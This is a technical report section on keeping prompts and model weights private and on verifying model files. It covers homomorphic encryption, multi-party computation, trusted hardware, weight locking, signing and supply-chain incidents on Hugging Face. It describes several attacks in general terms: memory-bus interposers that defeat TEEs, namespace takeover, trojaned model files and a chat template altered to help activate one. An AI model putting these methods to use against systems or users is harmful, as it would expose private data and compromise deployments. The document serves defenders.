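A rough calculation gives the speed of the same model without encryption. Llama-3-8B has about 8 billion weights, which take up 16 GB at the usual two bytes each. To write a token, the GPU must read all of them from memory once, and an 80 GB A100 reads about 2,000 GB per second. Each token therefore takes at least 8 milliseconds, and a 200-token answer at least 1.6 seconds. Real software is somewhat slower than this limit.

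By this measure, encryption makes the model about 12,000 times slower on Cachemir's figures and 39,000 times slower on ROSETTA's. The difference in cost is probably larger, because an ordinary server can read the weights once and use them for dozens of customers' conversations at once. Encrypted prompts from different customers use different keys, so the server can't pack them into one ciphertext.

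Many users don't need a host for Llama-3-8B, because at four bits per weight, a common level of compression, it takes up about 4 GB and runs on a good laptop. Encrypted inference would be more valuable for open-weight models that are too big for the user's own machine, but those need far more computation. Many very large models also save work by using only a few of their parts for each token. A server that can't read the token can't determine which parts to use, so it might have to run all of them.

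### Heracles, a chip for encrypted arithmetic

In early 2026 Intel demonstrated Heracles, a chip that only does homomorphic encryption. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it* reports Intel's claim that Heracles is 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Xeon processor on seven operations. In the demonstration, Heracles took 14 microseconds to answer a query that took a Xeon 15 milliseconds, according to All About Industries. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* describes the query as a voter's check of a digital ballot.

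Intel compared Heracles with an ordinary processor, but the systems in the table already run on GPUs, so they would gain much less than the 5,000-fold speedup that would nearly solve the problem. *Cachemir* found its GPU version 158 times faster than its processor version. Dividing Intel's figures by 158 leaves a gain of 7 to 35 times over a GPU, which would cut Cachemir's 97 seconds per token to between 3 and 14 seconds. This estimate is optimistic because Cachemir's processor had 192 threads and was probably much faster than Intel's 24-core Xeon.

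Memory is another obstacle. Heracles has 48 GB, less than Themis used for one short prompt and a small fraction of what Cachemir's encoded weights occupy. The chip would have to fetch or rebuild weights constantly, and the adapted THOR shows that this can take longer than the encrypted arithmetic itself. If the chip spent most of its time waiting for weights, its faster arithmetic would do little to speed up inference.

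There seem to be no public results for language models running on Heracles. ITdaily calls the chip a proof of concept and doubts that it is useful yet, partly because so few people run homomorphic workloads. The chip supports CKKS and bootstrapping, so researchers could in principle run a system like Themis on it. Privacy Guides' *Intel's Fully Homomorphic Encryption Chip Could Revolutionize Privacy* (2026) mentions a more distant possibility, which is using light to speed up homomorphic arithmetic, as the company Optalysys wants to do.

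### Splitting the prompt between servers

Multi-party computation (MPC) protects a prompt by splitting it among several computers, none of which can read it alone. Suppose the computers' arithmetic wraps around at 100, so that 117 counts as 17. A client can split the secret number 17 into three shares by choosing two at random, say 42 and 61, and setting the third to 14 so that they add up to 117. Someone who sees only 42 and 61 learns nothing about the secret, because the third share could be any number from 0 to 99, and each would give a different secret.

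PUMA, a system from 2023, uses three servers, each holding two of the three shares. To add two secret numbers, the servers add their shares. To multiply them, the servers also have to communicate. Each secret number is a sum of three shares, so the product has nine terms, and each server computes three of them. Each server then masks its result with a random number and sends it to one other server, so that every server again holds two shares of the answer. Running a language model requires a long series of these exchanges.

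Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) believed *PUMA* was the first system to run LLaMA-7B this way. With an 8-token prompt, the servers took about 200 seconds to produce one token and sent 1.79 GB of data. Producing two tokens took 365 seconds and 3.86 GB. If every further token took as much time and data as the second, a 200-token answer would take about nine hours and more than 400 GB of traffic. The output in their example matched the ordinary model's exactly.

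PUMA is safe only if at most one server is dishonest and that server still follows the protocol. Any two servers together hold all three shares, so they can read the prompt. The client needs three operators who won't collude or suffer the same break-in. But the test used three Alibaba Cloud machines on a very fast network, with a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds. Independent companies are more likely to have servers in different buildings or countries, where every exchange takes longer, so making the servers more independent is likely to make MPC slower.

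PUMA also hides the model's weights from the servers. Skipping this for an open-weight model should greatly reduce traffic, because a server can multiply its shares by a public number without communicating with the other servers. The servers would still need to communicate for steps such as softmax and to multiply two numbers that both come from the prompt.

*FESC* combines homomorphic encryption with MPC and doesn't need three companies. The server does most of the computation with homomorphic encryption, and the client and server use MPC to compute the functions that are awkward to handle that way. Since the client is one of the two parties, it doesn't have to trust two outsiders not to collude, but the client's device has to stay connected and do some of the computation.

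FESC is built for long documents. In an ordinary language model, doubling the prompt roughly quadruples the work of the attention step. FESC uses a Mamba model, which carries forward a running summary of the text, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. A 12-layer Mamba model processed 2,048 tokens in 77.3 minutes on one A100 and in 36 minutes on four. This model is smaller than Llama and of a different kind, and it needed extra training to work with the approximations, so a deployer can't simply download a popular chat model and run it with FESC.

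### How secure hardware keeps a prompt private

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor decrypts the prompt and runs the model normally, while preventing everyone else on the machine from observing the computation. The industry calls this confidential computing. Intel's *Encrypted Computing* describes homomorphic encryption as more private, since confidential computing only keeps data encrypted "for as long as possible".

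On an ordinary rented server, the host's administrators can read the memory of any program. In a TEE, the processor encrypts everything the protected program writes to memory, using a key that never leaves the chip, and decrypts it when the program reads it back. An administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is more convenient for a language model because its usual software can run with few changes.

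Most large models also need a GPU. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode in which the card and the processor's TEE agree on a key and encrypt the data that passes between them. The data is unencrypted inside the card, but the hardware blocks the host from reading it. TDX Connect is meant to extend TDX's protection to devices such as GPUs, and Intel (2026) advertises it as "end-to-end protection" for AI.

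A remote user can't see whether a TEE is really running, so the hardware provides evidence in the form of attestation:

1. When the protected software starts, the processor computes a hash of it.
2. The software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
3. The user sends a random number. The processor signs a statement containing that number, the software's hash and the new public key.
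4. The user's device checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and the hash against the software it expects. The random number shows that the statement isn't an old one.
5. The device encrypts the prompt with the public key, so that only the software inside the TEE can decrypt it.

The same process works for releasing keys. A hospital could store encrypted patient records and leave the key with a separate key server, which would release it only to a TEE with the right attestation. A developer could deliver encrypted weights the same way.

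Attestation works especially well with open-weight models. If the software is also public, anyone can inspect it, compute the expected hash and check that the host is running that version. If the software checks the weights' hash when it loads them, users can confirm that the host is running the right model, which Themis can't guarantee.

But attestation only identifies the software and doesn't show that it is safe. A program that writes prompts to an unprotected log will still do so inside a TEE. The Fireworks break-in put stored chat transcripts at risk, and a TEE around the model would not have protected copies that the service kept elsewhere.

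### Why a TEE is so much faster

In a TEE the processor works on ordinary numbers, so it needs no polynomials, rotations or bootstrapping. The main extra work is encrypting data on its way in and out. For a language model on a GPU this work is fairly light, because the weights cross to the card only once, when the model loads, and a typical prompt or answer is only a few kilobytes of text. A CPU has more to do because it must reread the weights from encrypted memory for every token. Either way, the TEE adds a fraction of the normal running time, while homomorphic encryption multiplies that time by thousands.

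The choice of software can also greatly affect speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which studies TEEs on processors and GPUs, compared several programs for running Llama2-7B on Intel processors. Intel's own extension, which uses special matrix circuits in the processor, was the fastest. The popular program vLLM was 50% slower, and Hugging Face's standard library was 100% slower. A deployer who moves a model from a GPU to a processor TEE could lose more speed by choosing a slower program than by turning on the protection.

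### Attacks through the memory bus

Memory encryption has to keep up with the processor, so chip makers have accepted some weaknesses in return for speed. On current server chips, the same value stored at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The chips also can't reliably detect when someone has replaced a ciphertext with an older one. An attacker needs access to the ciphertexts to make much use of either weakness.

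Someone with physical access to a server can attack its secure hardware by placing a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket. Three attacks published in 2025 used this method. WireTap and TEE.fail recorded the encrypted memory traffic and looked for repeated ciphertexts, which can reveal what the processor is working on. Battering RAM redirected the processor's memory requests so that the attacker could interfere with protected data.

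The most serious result is a stolen attestation key. A host that has one can sign a statement that a TEE is running the right software, then run that software without protection and read every prompt. The user's device would accept the signature. The GPU doesn't prevent this, because prompts pass through the CPU first.

Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That matches their stated threat models, but it leaves a large gap for anyone who wants protection from a curious host, because the host owns the machines and is best placed to open one and insert a circuit board.

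How much this matters depends on the host. A large cloud company controls who can enter its data centres, and a technician would have to get past colleagues and cameras. A small company renting out a few servers may have nobody watching. A TEE still offers protection against intruders who come in over the network, as they did at Fireworks, because they can't physically reach the memory modules.

Remote attackers can instead look for mistakes in a TEE's firmware, the built-in software that manages it. Intel, which competes with AMD, says that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential-computing firmware than Intel did between 2023 and 2025. A higher count can also mean that a company looks harder or discloses more. Firmware flaws are easier to fix than weaknesses in how a chip encrypts its memory, because the maker can send out an update.

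### Choosing between them

The next table compares the methods for a 200-token answer from a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It includes running the model on the user's own machine, which is possible only because the weights are open.

| Method | What the user has to trust | Time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | The mathematics and the client's software; the host too, for a correct answer | 5 to 27 hours | Sharing decrypted scores can reveal the key |
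| MPC with three servers | That no two servers collude and that all follow the protocol | About 9 hours, extrapolated from PUMA | Two dishonest servers, or a break-in at two of them |
| TEE | The chip maker, the attested software and anyone who can touch the machine | Seconds | Memory-bus attacks, firmware flaws, software that leaks |
| Own machine | The machine itself and the downloaded files | Under a minute on a good laptop | Malware, theft, a harmful model file |

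For a chat service, the TEE is the only method in the table that lets a user rent a machine, keep the prompt hidden from most attackers and still get an answer in a reasonable time. A company mainly worried about break-ins at its host gets considerable protection for a small loss of speed. It should ask where the servers are and who can physically reach them, because attestation can't verify either.

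If the host is the threat, running a smaller open-weight model in-house is usually better. Homomorphic encryption is worth considering when that's impossible and the task is small, such as flagging overnight which of a few confidential documents need a lawyer. Each document would need only one pass and a one-token answer. At Themis's speed, one H100 could process about ten short documents an hour.

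## Can weights be handed out in encrypted or locked form?

Encrypted prompts and secure hardware keep a user's text from whoever runs the model. A developer may instead want to let other people run a model on their own machines without giving them a copy they can keep, change or pass on. Researchers have proposed encrypting the weights, tying them to particular hardware and holding back a small but essential part of them. How well these methods protect the weights depends largely on whether a complete, readable set is ever in memory that the user controls.

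### Encrypted model files

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an encrypted version of safetensors, a common file format for weights. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, dimensions and position of each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix). The weights follow in the body. Software can read the header first and then load only the tensors it needs.

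CryptoTensors leaves the file's header readable and encrypts the body, using a different random key for each tensor. The file includes these keys, but they are themselves encrypted ("wrapped") with a master key held on a key server. The header also contains the developer's access rules and the key server's address. A digital signature reveals any change to the header.

When a deployer opens the file, the loading software does the following:

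1. It checks the header's signature.
2. It checks the machine against the developer's local rules, such as a list of approved devices.
3. It sends the header and its measurements of the machine to the key server, which checks the signature again and applies its own rules.
4. If the machine passes, the key server sends back the master key.
5. The loader unwraps each tensor's key when the model needs that tensor, decrypts the tensor and keeps the readable version in memory.

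In tests with Hugging Face's Transformers library, loading an encrypted copy of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B took 25.6 seconds, compared with 4.6 seconds for the unencrypted version. Once loaded, it generated text just as fast. Most of the delay came from copying data in memory, and a better implementation could probably avoid much of it. For one 300 MiB tensor, decryption accounted for about 14% of the loading time. Encryption added less than 100 KB to the file.

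Zhu and colleagues designed the format to protect against an attacker who has the file but not the keys, and they assume the key server is trustworthy. Someone who copies the file from a hub or a backup disk without the keys gets nothing usable.

An authorised user, by contrast, should be able to copy the weights, because step 5 leaves them readable in the ordinary memory of a machine that the user controls. The library's save function writes an unencrypted file unless the caller asks for encryption, so a few lines of code should be enough to load the model and save an open copy. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from the design. The access rules don't prevent it either, because the user can edit the software that checks the local rules, and the key server has to rely on what that software reports.

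A TEE would help here, because the key server could release the master key only to attested software that never saves the weights. CryptoTensors allows this, since its rules can require an attestation report. The safety of the weights would then depend on the TEE, and a user who owns the machine has the physical access needed for the known memory-bus attacks.

### Computing on encrypted weights

With homomorphic encryption, the developer would publish encrypted weights, and users would compute on them without their machines ever decrypting them. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which only the developer can encrypt inputs, and users get encrypted inputs through an API, an online service that their software can call.

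With a standard homomorphic scheme, however, control over the inputs isn't enough, because a user can combine encrypted weights with unencrypted inputs. Suppose the developer uses the toy scheme with the secret number 7 and a scale of 100, and encrypts the weights 4 and 1 as (12, 485) and (20, 238). A user with the inputs 3 and 5 multiplies the first pair by 3 and the second by 5, then adds the results to get (136, 2645), which is a valid encryption of 4 × 3 + 1 × 5.

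Only the developer can read the result, by subtracting 7 × 136 from 2645, which leaves 1693, or 17 after scaling and rounding. The developer therefore controls access to the results by controlling decryption. Giving the user the key would expose the weights, because the same key decrypts them: 485 − 7 × 12 is 401, or 4 after scaling and rounding.

To run the model without the developer's involvement, the user would need a program that reveals its answers but nothing about its inner workings. Cryptographers call this obfuscation, and it is even less practical than homomorphic encryption. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate for a program that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1. The obfuscated version would take up 11.6 GB and need 77 seconds per run.

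Text generation increases the user's dependence on the developer. The user normally has to know each token before starting the pass for the next one, so a 200-token answer would need 200 decryptions by the developer. In principle, the user could choose each token under encryption and contact the developer only once, at the end. But this would be very slow, because each pass of Llama 3 scores about 128,000 possible tokens, and the user would have to find the largest of those encrypted scores at every step.

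The developer also has to be careful about what it decrypts. A dishonest user could submit (12, 485), an encrypted weight instead of an answer, and get back 4. The developer can't tell the difference because all ciphertexts look like random numbers. Returning only the chosen token instead of the scores would slow this theft considerably, and would also keep shared CKKS results from revealing the key. The user could still learn a little from each false request. A cryptographic proof that the user ran the model correctly would prevent that, but it would add even more computation.

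An ordinary API already gives a developer control over every request. Encrypted weights would give the developer the same control, but they would move the computation to the user's machines and make it thousands of times larger, so the user would pay far more for computing than the developer saved.

Privacy might improve somewhat, because the prompt could stay on the user's machine. But the developer would see each token of the answer as it decrypted it, and an answer usually reveals a lot about the prompt. The user could hide the answer by adding a random number to each encrypted score and subtracting it after decryption. The developer would then see only meaningless numbers and could no longer notice misuse or stolen weights.

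### Why encrypted weights limit the size of the model

Casper and colleagues say that existing frameworks can only practically handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Themis and Cachemir run a model with 8 billion. The figures differ partly because Casper and colleagues are describing practical use, and few people would consider six minutes per token practical. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed several minutes per pass for a model of only about 100 million parameters. The 8-billion-parameter results are also newer than the 2025 framework that Casper and colleagues give as their example.

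Themis also encrypts only the prompt and leaves the weights readable. Encrypting both would be much harder, as a rough storage calculation shows. With Themis's settings, a ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and consists of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each. Each coefficient usually takes 8 bytes for every factor left in the modulus, and at least two factors must remain for the user to multiply by the weight once. That comes to 64 bytes per weight, or about 512 GB for 8 billion weights, compared with 16 GB for the ordinary model. Compression might halve this, but deeper computations would need more factors and more space.

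Systems with readable weights can also save memory by storing the weights in their ordinary form and encoding them only when needed. With encrypted weights, the user's machine has to store the full ciphertexts and move them to the processor for every token. Each multiplication by a weight would also be harder because it would involve two ciphertexts. Running an encrypted 8-billion-parameter model is possible, but it would be slower than systems that are already too slow for conversation.

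### Locks tied to particular hardware

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan et al., 2024) explores lower-overhead ways to stop someone who has stolen a model from running it on other machines. The paper calls a lock "soft" if the model still runs on the wrong hardware, but slowly or badly.

One soft lock uses the fact that only some chips run faster when many of a model's weights are zero. The developer fine-tunes the model to be accurate when a certain share of its weights, p₁, has been set to zero and inaccurate at another share, p₂. Training minimises

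E(p₁) + λ · (ε − E(p₂))²

where E is the model's error at a given share of zeros. The first term makes the model accurate at p₁. The second pushes the error at p₂ toward a high target, ε, and λ sets how much this matters compared with accuracy. A thief can undo the lock by fine-tuning the model again, and Clifford and colleagues rate the cost as moderate.

A hard lock scrambles the weights with a fingerprint of the approved device, so the model doesn't work at all without it. One such fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. This gives at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, and every card of the same type may give the same value. Clifford and colleagues publish the values for several common cards, including NVIDIA's A100. They rate this lock as hard to break, assuming the attacker has no access to the approved hardware, but anyone can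 rent an A100.

A stronger fingerprint comes from tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip's memory cells start up in a slightly different pattern. This fingerprint, called a physical unclonable function, provides enough randomness for standard encryption. Clifford and colleagues consider it infeasible to break without the device. The device still has to decrypt the weights to use them, and their threat model excludes attackers with physical access to it. They also say that none of their locks provides security on its own.

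A more radical option is to build the weights permanently into a chip, so the buyer never receives a file to copy. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from Taalas that each run a single model at about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as a GPU. The drawback is that changing the built-in weights requires making a new chip. Taalas says its chip for Llama 3.1 8B still supports fine-tuning through small sets of extra weights.

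Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to help with safety only in niche applications, because specialised secure hardware may be too expensive for smaller developers.

### Keeping the essential part on a server

SLIP, which Refael and colleagues developed mostly at Microsoft, splits a model between the user's device and a server that the developer trusts. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, breaks a weight matrix into a sum of simpler components ranked from largest to smallest. In selected layers, the server keeps the few largest components and the device gets the rest. In some types of layer, removing fewer than ten components from a single block raised the model's perplexity from around 10 to the thousands.

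At each split layer, the device and the server multiply the same input by their own parts of the matrix, and the server adds the results. The server has to hide the true inputs and outputs, because a device that saw enough of them could solve for the missing weights. Suppose the device holds the weight 4 and the true input is 3. The server adds a random mask of 50 and sends 53. The device returns 212, and the server subtracts 4 × 50 = 200 to get 12.

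The server computes the 200 in advance. Each mask can be used only once, and preparing it takes the same multiplication that the device is meant to do for the server. In a simulation with a simplified version of Llama 2, the server did only 1.5% of the operations, but this figure seems to leave out the preparation. SLIP may therefore save the server less work than it appears to, at least in the layers that are split.

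Refael and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could repair the exposed part on the device by fine-tuning it on a public dataset. They used Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Recovery failed when the device held 92% to 97.5% of the model, and became easier when it held more. This is encouraging, but they tested only one model and used a lightweight form of fine-tuning. An attacker with more data and a larger budget might do better.

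Their mathematical proof assumes that the exposed part is useless to an attacker, which is what the experiment was meant to test, so it can't answer that question. It also assumes that the device follows the protocol, even though their threat model gives the attacker full control of the device. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that SLIP doesn't stop anyone from training an imitation on the model's answers.

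Casper and colleagues are more pessimistic about splitting. They report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of small models, and that researchers don't yet know how much the effort required grows with the size of the model or the hidden share. Splitting also requires a connection for every token, which adds delay and rules out offline use.

### Hiding part of the weights on the device

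*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for phones that doesn't need a server during use. It removes the largest components of a model's weight matrices and moves them into a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights normally used for fine-tuning. It then separates part of the adapter as a key, which stays in the phone's secure hardware. Without the key, a phone produces meaningless images or text instead of the fine-tuned model's normal output.

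In one test, a protected copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned without the key. The table gives the fine-tuned copy's CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption. The original model scored 0.267.

| Components removed per matrix | Score before the attack | After 1,000 training examples | After 10,000 | After 100,000 | Extra running time on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
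| 1 | 0.125 | 0.193 | 0.242 | 0.249 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.159 | 0.211 | 0.231 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 0.127 | 0.147 | 0.201 | 0.220 | 19% |
| 64 | 0.132 | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.187 | 28% |

Ahn and colleagues recommend removing four components. With those removed, an attack that made only one pass through 100,000 examples recovered about three-quarters of the lost score, though they describe the result as far below the original. Removing 64 components cut the recovery to about two-fifths but made the model slower. LoREnc therefore seems to make theft harder without preventing it.

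The evidence for language models is thinner. Without the key, Llama 3's perplexity rose by 8,793, making the protected model useless as it stood. Ahn and colleagues didn't report trying to repair it. They also exclude attacks that steal the key, although the phone needs the key whenever it runs the model.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) explains how attackers broke some earlier schemes of this kind. One scheme altered only 0.002% of a model's weights. Trained weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size, and the altered ones stood out as clusters, so an attacker could find them and retrain only those. Other schemes scrambled every weight, but the originals were so similar to a public model's weights that attackers could work out the scrambling by comparison.

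Zheng and colleagues' own method protects image-recognition networks, which slide small filters over a picture. It scrambles the filters, adds decoys and keeps the instructions for undoing this in a TEE. They compared attackers who had the scrambled weights with attackers who could only query the model and train an imitation on its answers. Copies made with the scrambled weights were only 0.56 times as accurate as those made from queries alone.

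That number probably overstates the protection. An attacker can always ignore the scrambled weights and train an imitation, so a sensible attacker should never do worse than 1.0. The low ratio suggests that using the scrambled weights made the tested attacks perform worse, which a better attack would avoid. The efficient version of the method also seems to have a weakness. It subtracts the same hidden mixture from every filter in a layer, so subtracting one scrambled filter from another cancels the mixture and leaves the true difference between them. The reported tests don't include an attack that uses this. They also cover only small image networks, assume the TEE is perfectly secure and leave the attention layers of language models to future work.

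Partial hiding could be especially weak for a private fine-tune of an open-weight model. The attacker can download the public original, and fine-tuning often changes the largest components very little. The attacker may therefore be able to replace the components that SLIP or LoREnc hides with those from the original. Neither paper reports a test of this, and a company should see one before relying on either method.

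### When restricted access is useful

These methods provide restricted access rather than an open-weight release, because the user still depends on the developer's key, server or chip. If a user can freely copy and change the weights, the lock has failed. Once a developer publishes the readable weights, locking other copies is pointless.

Before such a release, a developer could give a few outside testers an encrypted model that runs only in attested TEEs, and stop issuing keys if the testers found something dangerous. An API is simpler if the testers only need to send prompts, but an encrypted copy is more useful when they want to try the model on confidential records that they can't send to the developer. Any tester with physical access to a machine running the model could leak it, and after a single leak the developer could no longer decide whether to release it.

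Encrypted files are a better fit for a company that wants to protect its own fine-tuned model. Because the company both develops and deploys the model, it doesn't have to worry about an authorised customer copying the weights. Its main concern is a thief who gets into its storage or its host's, as the intruders at Fireworks did when they took incomplete models. Encryption would make the stolen files useless unless the thief also got the keys or read the weights from a running machine. If the fine-tuning is in a separate adapter, the company only needs to encrypt the adapter, since the rest of the model is already public.

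## How can a deployer know who published a model file?

Encryption can keep private weights from people who shouldn't have them, but a deployer who downloads public weights needs to know whether the files came from the developer named on the page and whether anyone has changed them since.

A deployer can partly check who published a model file by comparing its hash with one the developer has published. But a hash on the same page as the download adds little protection, since anyone who could replace the file could probably replace the hash too. A digital signature is harder to fake because making one requires a private key that the hub doesn't have.

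### From a folder of files to one signature

In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer worked with it on the accompanying software. As OpenSSF describes the format, one signature covers a whole release, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. Signing works as follows:

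1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature together in one small extra file and leaves the model's own files unchanged.
5. If the developer uses Sigstore, a free signing service, the software also records the signature in a public log.

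Before loading the model, the deployer's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature. This usually takes less than a minute for a 16 GB model.

Small numbers can show how the signature works. Suppose the manifest's hash is 4, the developer's private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign, the developer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. That remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash.

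If an attacker changes a file, the manifest's hash changes too, say to 5. The old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. The right signature for 5 would be 14, but computing it requires the private key. In this example, an attacker could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real signature schemes use numbers far too large for that, and often a different formula.

A single signature for the whole folder also protects against an attacker mixing files from different releases. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an outdated chat template, and every signature would still be valid.

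Google recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads it to a hub, when a deployer chooses it for a product, and when another team trains it further. Different companies often handle these stages, and any of them could receive an altered copy from the one before.

### Signing without keeping a key

Hugging Face has long let developers sign their uploads with GPG, an older signing tool. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), reports that few did, probably because managing keys is tedious and easy to get wrong. A developer who loses the key can't sign the next release, and anyone who steals it can impersonate the developer until someone notices.

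Sigstore avoids long-lived keys by relying on an account the developer already has:

1. The signing software creates a temporary pair of keys.
2. The developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues a signed token confirming who logged in.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links the temporary public key to that identity. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
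4. The software signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in the log, with the time.
5. It discards the private key.

People call this keyless signing, although it uses a key for a few minutes. The log lets a deployer check years later that the developer signed while the certificate was valid.

The log must be hard to alter, so Sigstore arranges its entries in a tree of hashes. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. Changing any old entry would change this final hash. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes, because about 20 rounds of pairing reduce a million entries to one hash.

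Under this design, someone who has taken over a developer's account can still sign a second, malicious version and send it to one victim. Google's claim that the design rules out "split-view attacks", in which an attacker shows different people different versions, therefore seems a little too strong. The signature would appear in the log, where the real developer could find it, but this helps only if developers watch the log for signatures they didn't make.

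An impostor can log in under its own name and make a valid signature, so a deployer who checks only that a valid signature exists learns almost nothing. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the signer's expected identity and login provider. The deployer needs to get these from a reliable source, such as the developer's own website, because the model's page on the hub could be fake.

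Some companies may not want their staff's email addresses in a public log, or may already manage their own keys. OpenSSF lets them use ordinary key pairs or certificates with the same file format, but they have to protect those keys themselves.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA signs each version of its models with OMS. HiddenLayer lists NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle as hubs adopting the standard. Nobody seems to have published how many developers sign their models in 2026, or how many deployers check the signatures.

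The number of deployers who check signatures could well be small. When Google announced the first stable version of the software, it described building signing into hubs and machine-learning frameworks as a future plan. Until that happens, a deployer has to install a separate program and run it before loading each model. The history of GPG on Hugging Face suggests that most people won't check signatures unless checking becomes automatic.

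### Fake models under familiar names

The people behind the fake Privacy Filter tried to make it look popular. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). A function in the loader script, named as if it verified checksums, turned off a security check on the internet connection, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it.

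If OpenAI had signed the genuine model, anyone who required its signature could have detected the fake. A signature check wouldn't have helped people who followed the page's instructions and ran the script straight away. A hash would also have given limited protection. The script fetched its command from another site, so the attackers could change what it did without changing any file on Hugging Face.

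In October 2026 Pluto Security reported a campaign that used fake versions of Qwen2, an older Alibaba model. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The attackers presented them as small test models, apparently to attract people who run servers with graphics cards. The most popular repository, with 28,412 downloads, contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's hardware, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

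Pluto Security warns that download counts are again a poor measure of the number of victims. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in. Hugging Face's automatic scanners had missed the malicious code. After Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

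A company that accepted only models signed by Alibaba's Qwen team would have rejected all of these. It would also have rejected many useful small or converted models that come from volunteers who don't sign anything. Someone who just wants a tiny model to test a new server may not care much who made it, and would probably turn the check off. The victims had also turned on trust_remote_code, a setting that allows a model's own scripts to run. Leaving it off would have stopped this attack without any signatures.

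### When a trusted name changes hands

A model's name on Hugging Face consists of its author's account name and the model's title. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that when an author deletes an account, someone else can register the account name and upload a different model under the old title. Any program that still downloads the model by name will then get the replacement.

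Transferred models are more dangerous than deleted ones. A deleted model causes an error until someone takes over its name, which gives the deployer a chance to notice. If one company buys another and moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so they still work. If the company later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect ends and users get the attacker's model with no interruption.

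Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on two large cloud services. They looked for models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered but whose authors had left Hugging Face. For each service, they took over an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing a program that connected back to their computers. When they deployed these models, they gained access to the environments running them. On Vertex AI this was a container with limited permissions, while on Azure they got the permissions of the endpoint that served the model. They removed the malicious files afterwards.

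They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment, but Saraf and Balassiano say the risk remains for anyone who downloads models by name alone.

A signature would be particularly useful here because the name is correct and the deployer may have used it safely for years, so little else would arouse suspicion. A deployer who had recorded the original developer's signing identity would see that the new files lacked the developer's signature. However, keyless signing could have a similar weakness. If a company signs with an email address and later gives up its web domain, whoever buys the domain might be able to log in as the old signer.

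Saraf and Balassiano recommend a simpler measure called pinning, in which the deployer requests one exact version of a model. Hugging Face identifies each version by a hash, so an attacker who takes over the model's name can't supply a different model under the same hash. They also advise keeping a checked copy in the deployer's own storage. Neither measure requires the developer to sign anything.

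Pinning proves only that the model is the same one as before, so it can't help if the first download was already malicious. In the largest campaign that Düzgün found, the attackers first uploaded model files with a trojan hidden at the end, and later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command to unpack it. A deployer who had pinned the early version would have kept the hidden trojan but avoided the template that helped to activate it.

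### When an intruder gets into the hub

The attackers in the cases so far used a hub the way anyone can, but the intruder in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face got inside the hub's own systems. According to Hugging Face, the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in its dataset-processing software. This let the intruder run code on one of the company's machines, collect passwords and access keys for other systems there, and then spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

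The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of altered public models and confirmed that its published software was clean. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the company also found no database changes from the machines it examined, but cautions that the absence of an altered package doesn't prove that the intruder lacked the access to alter one.

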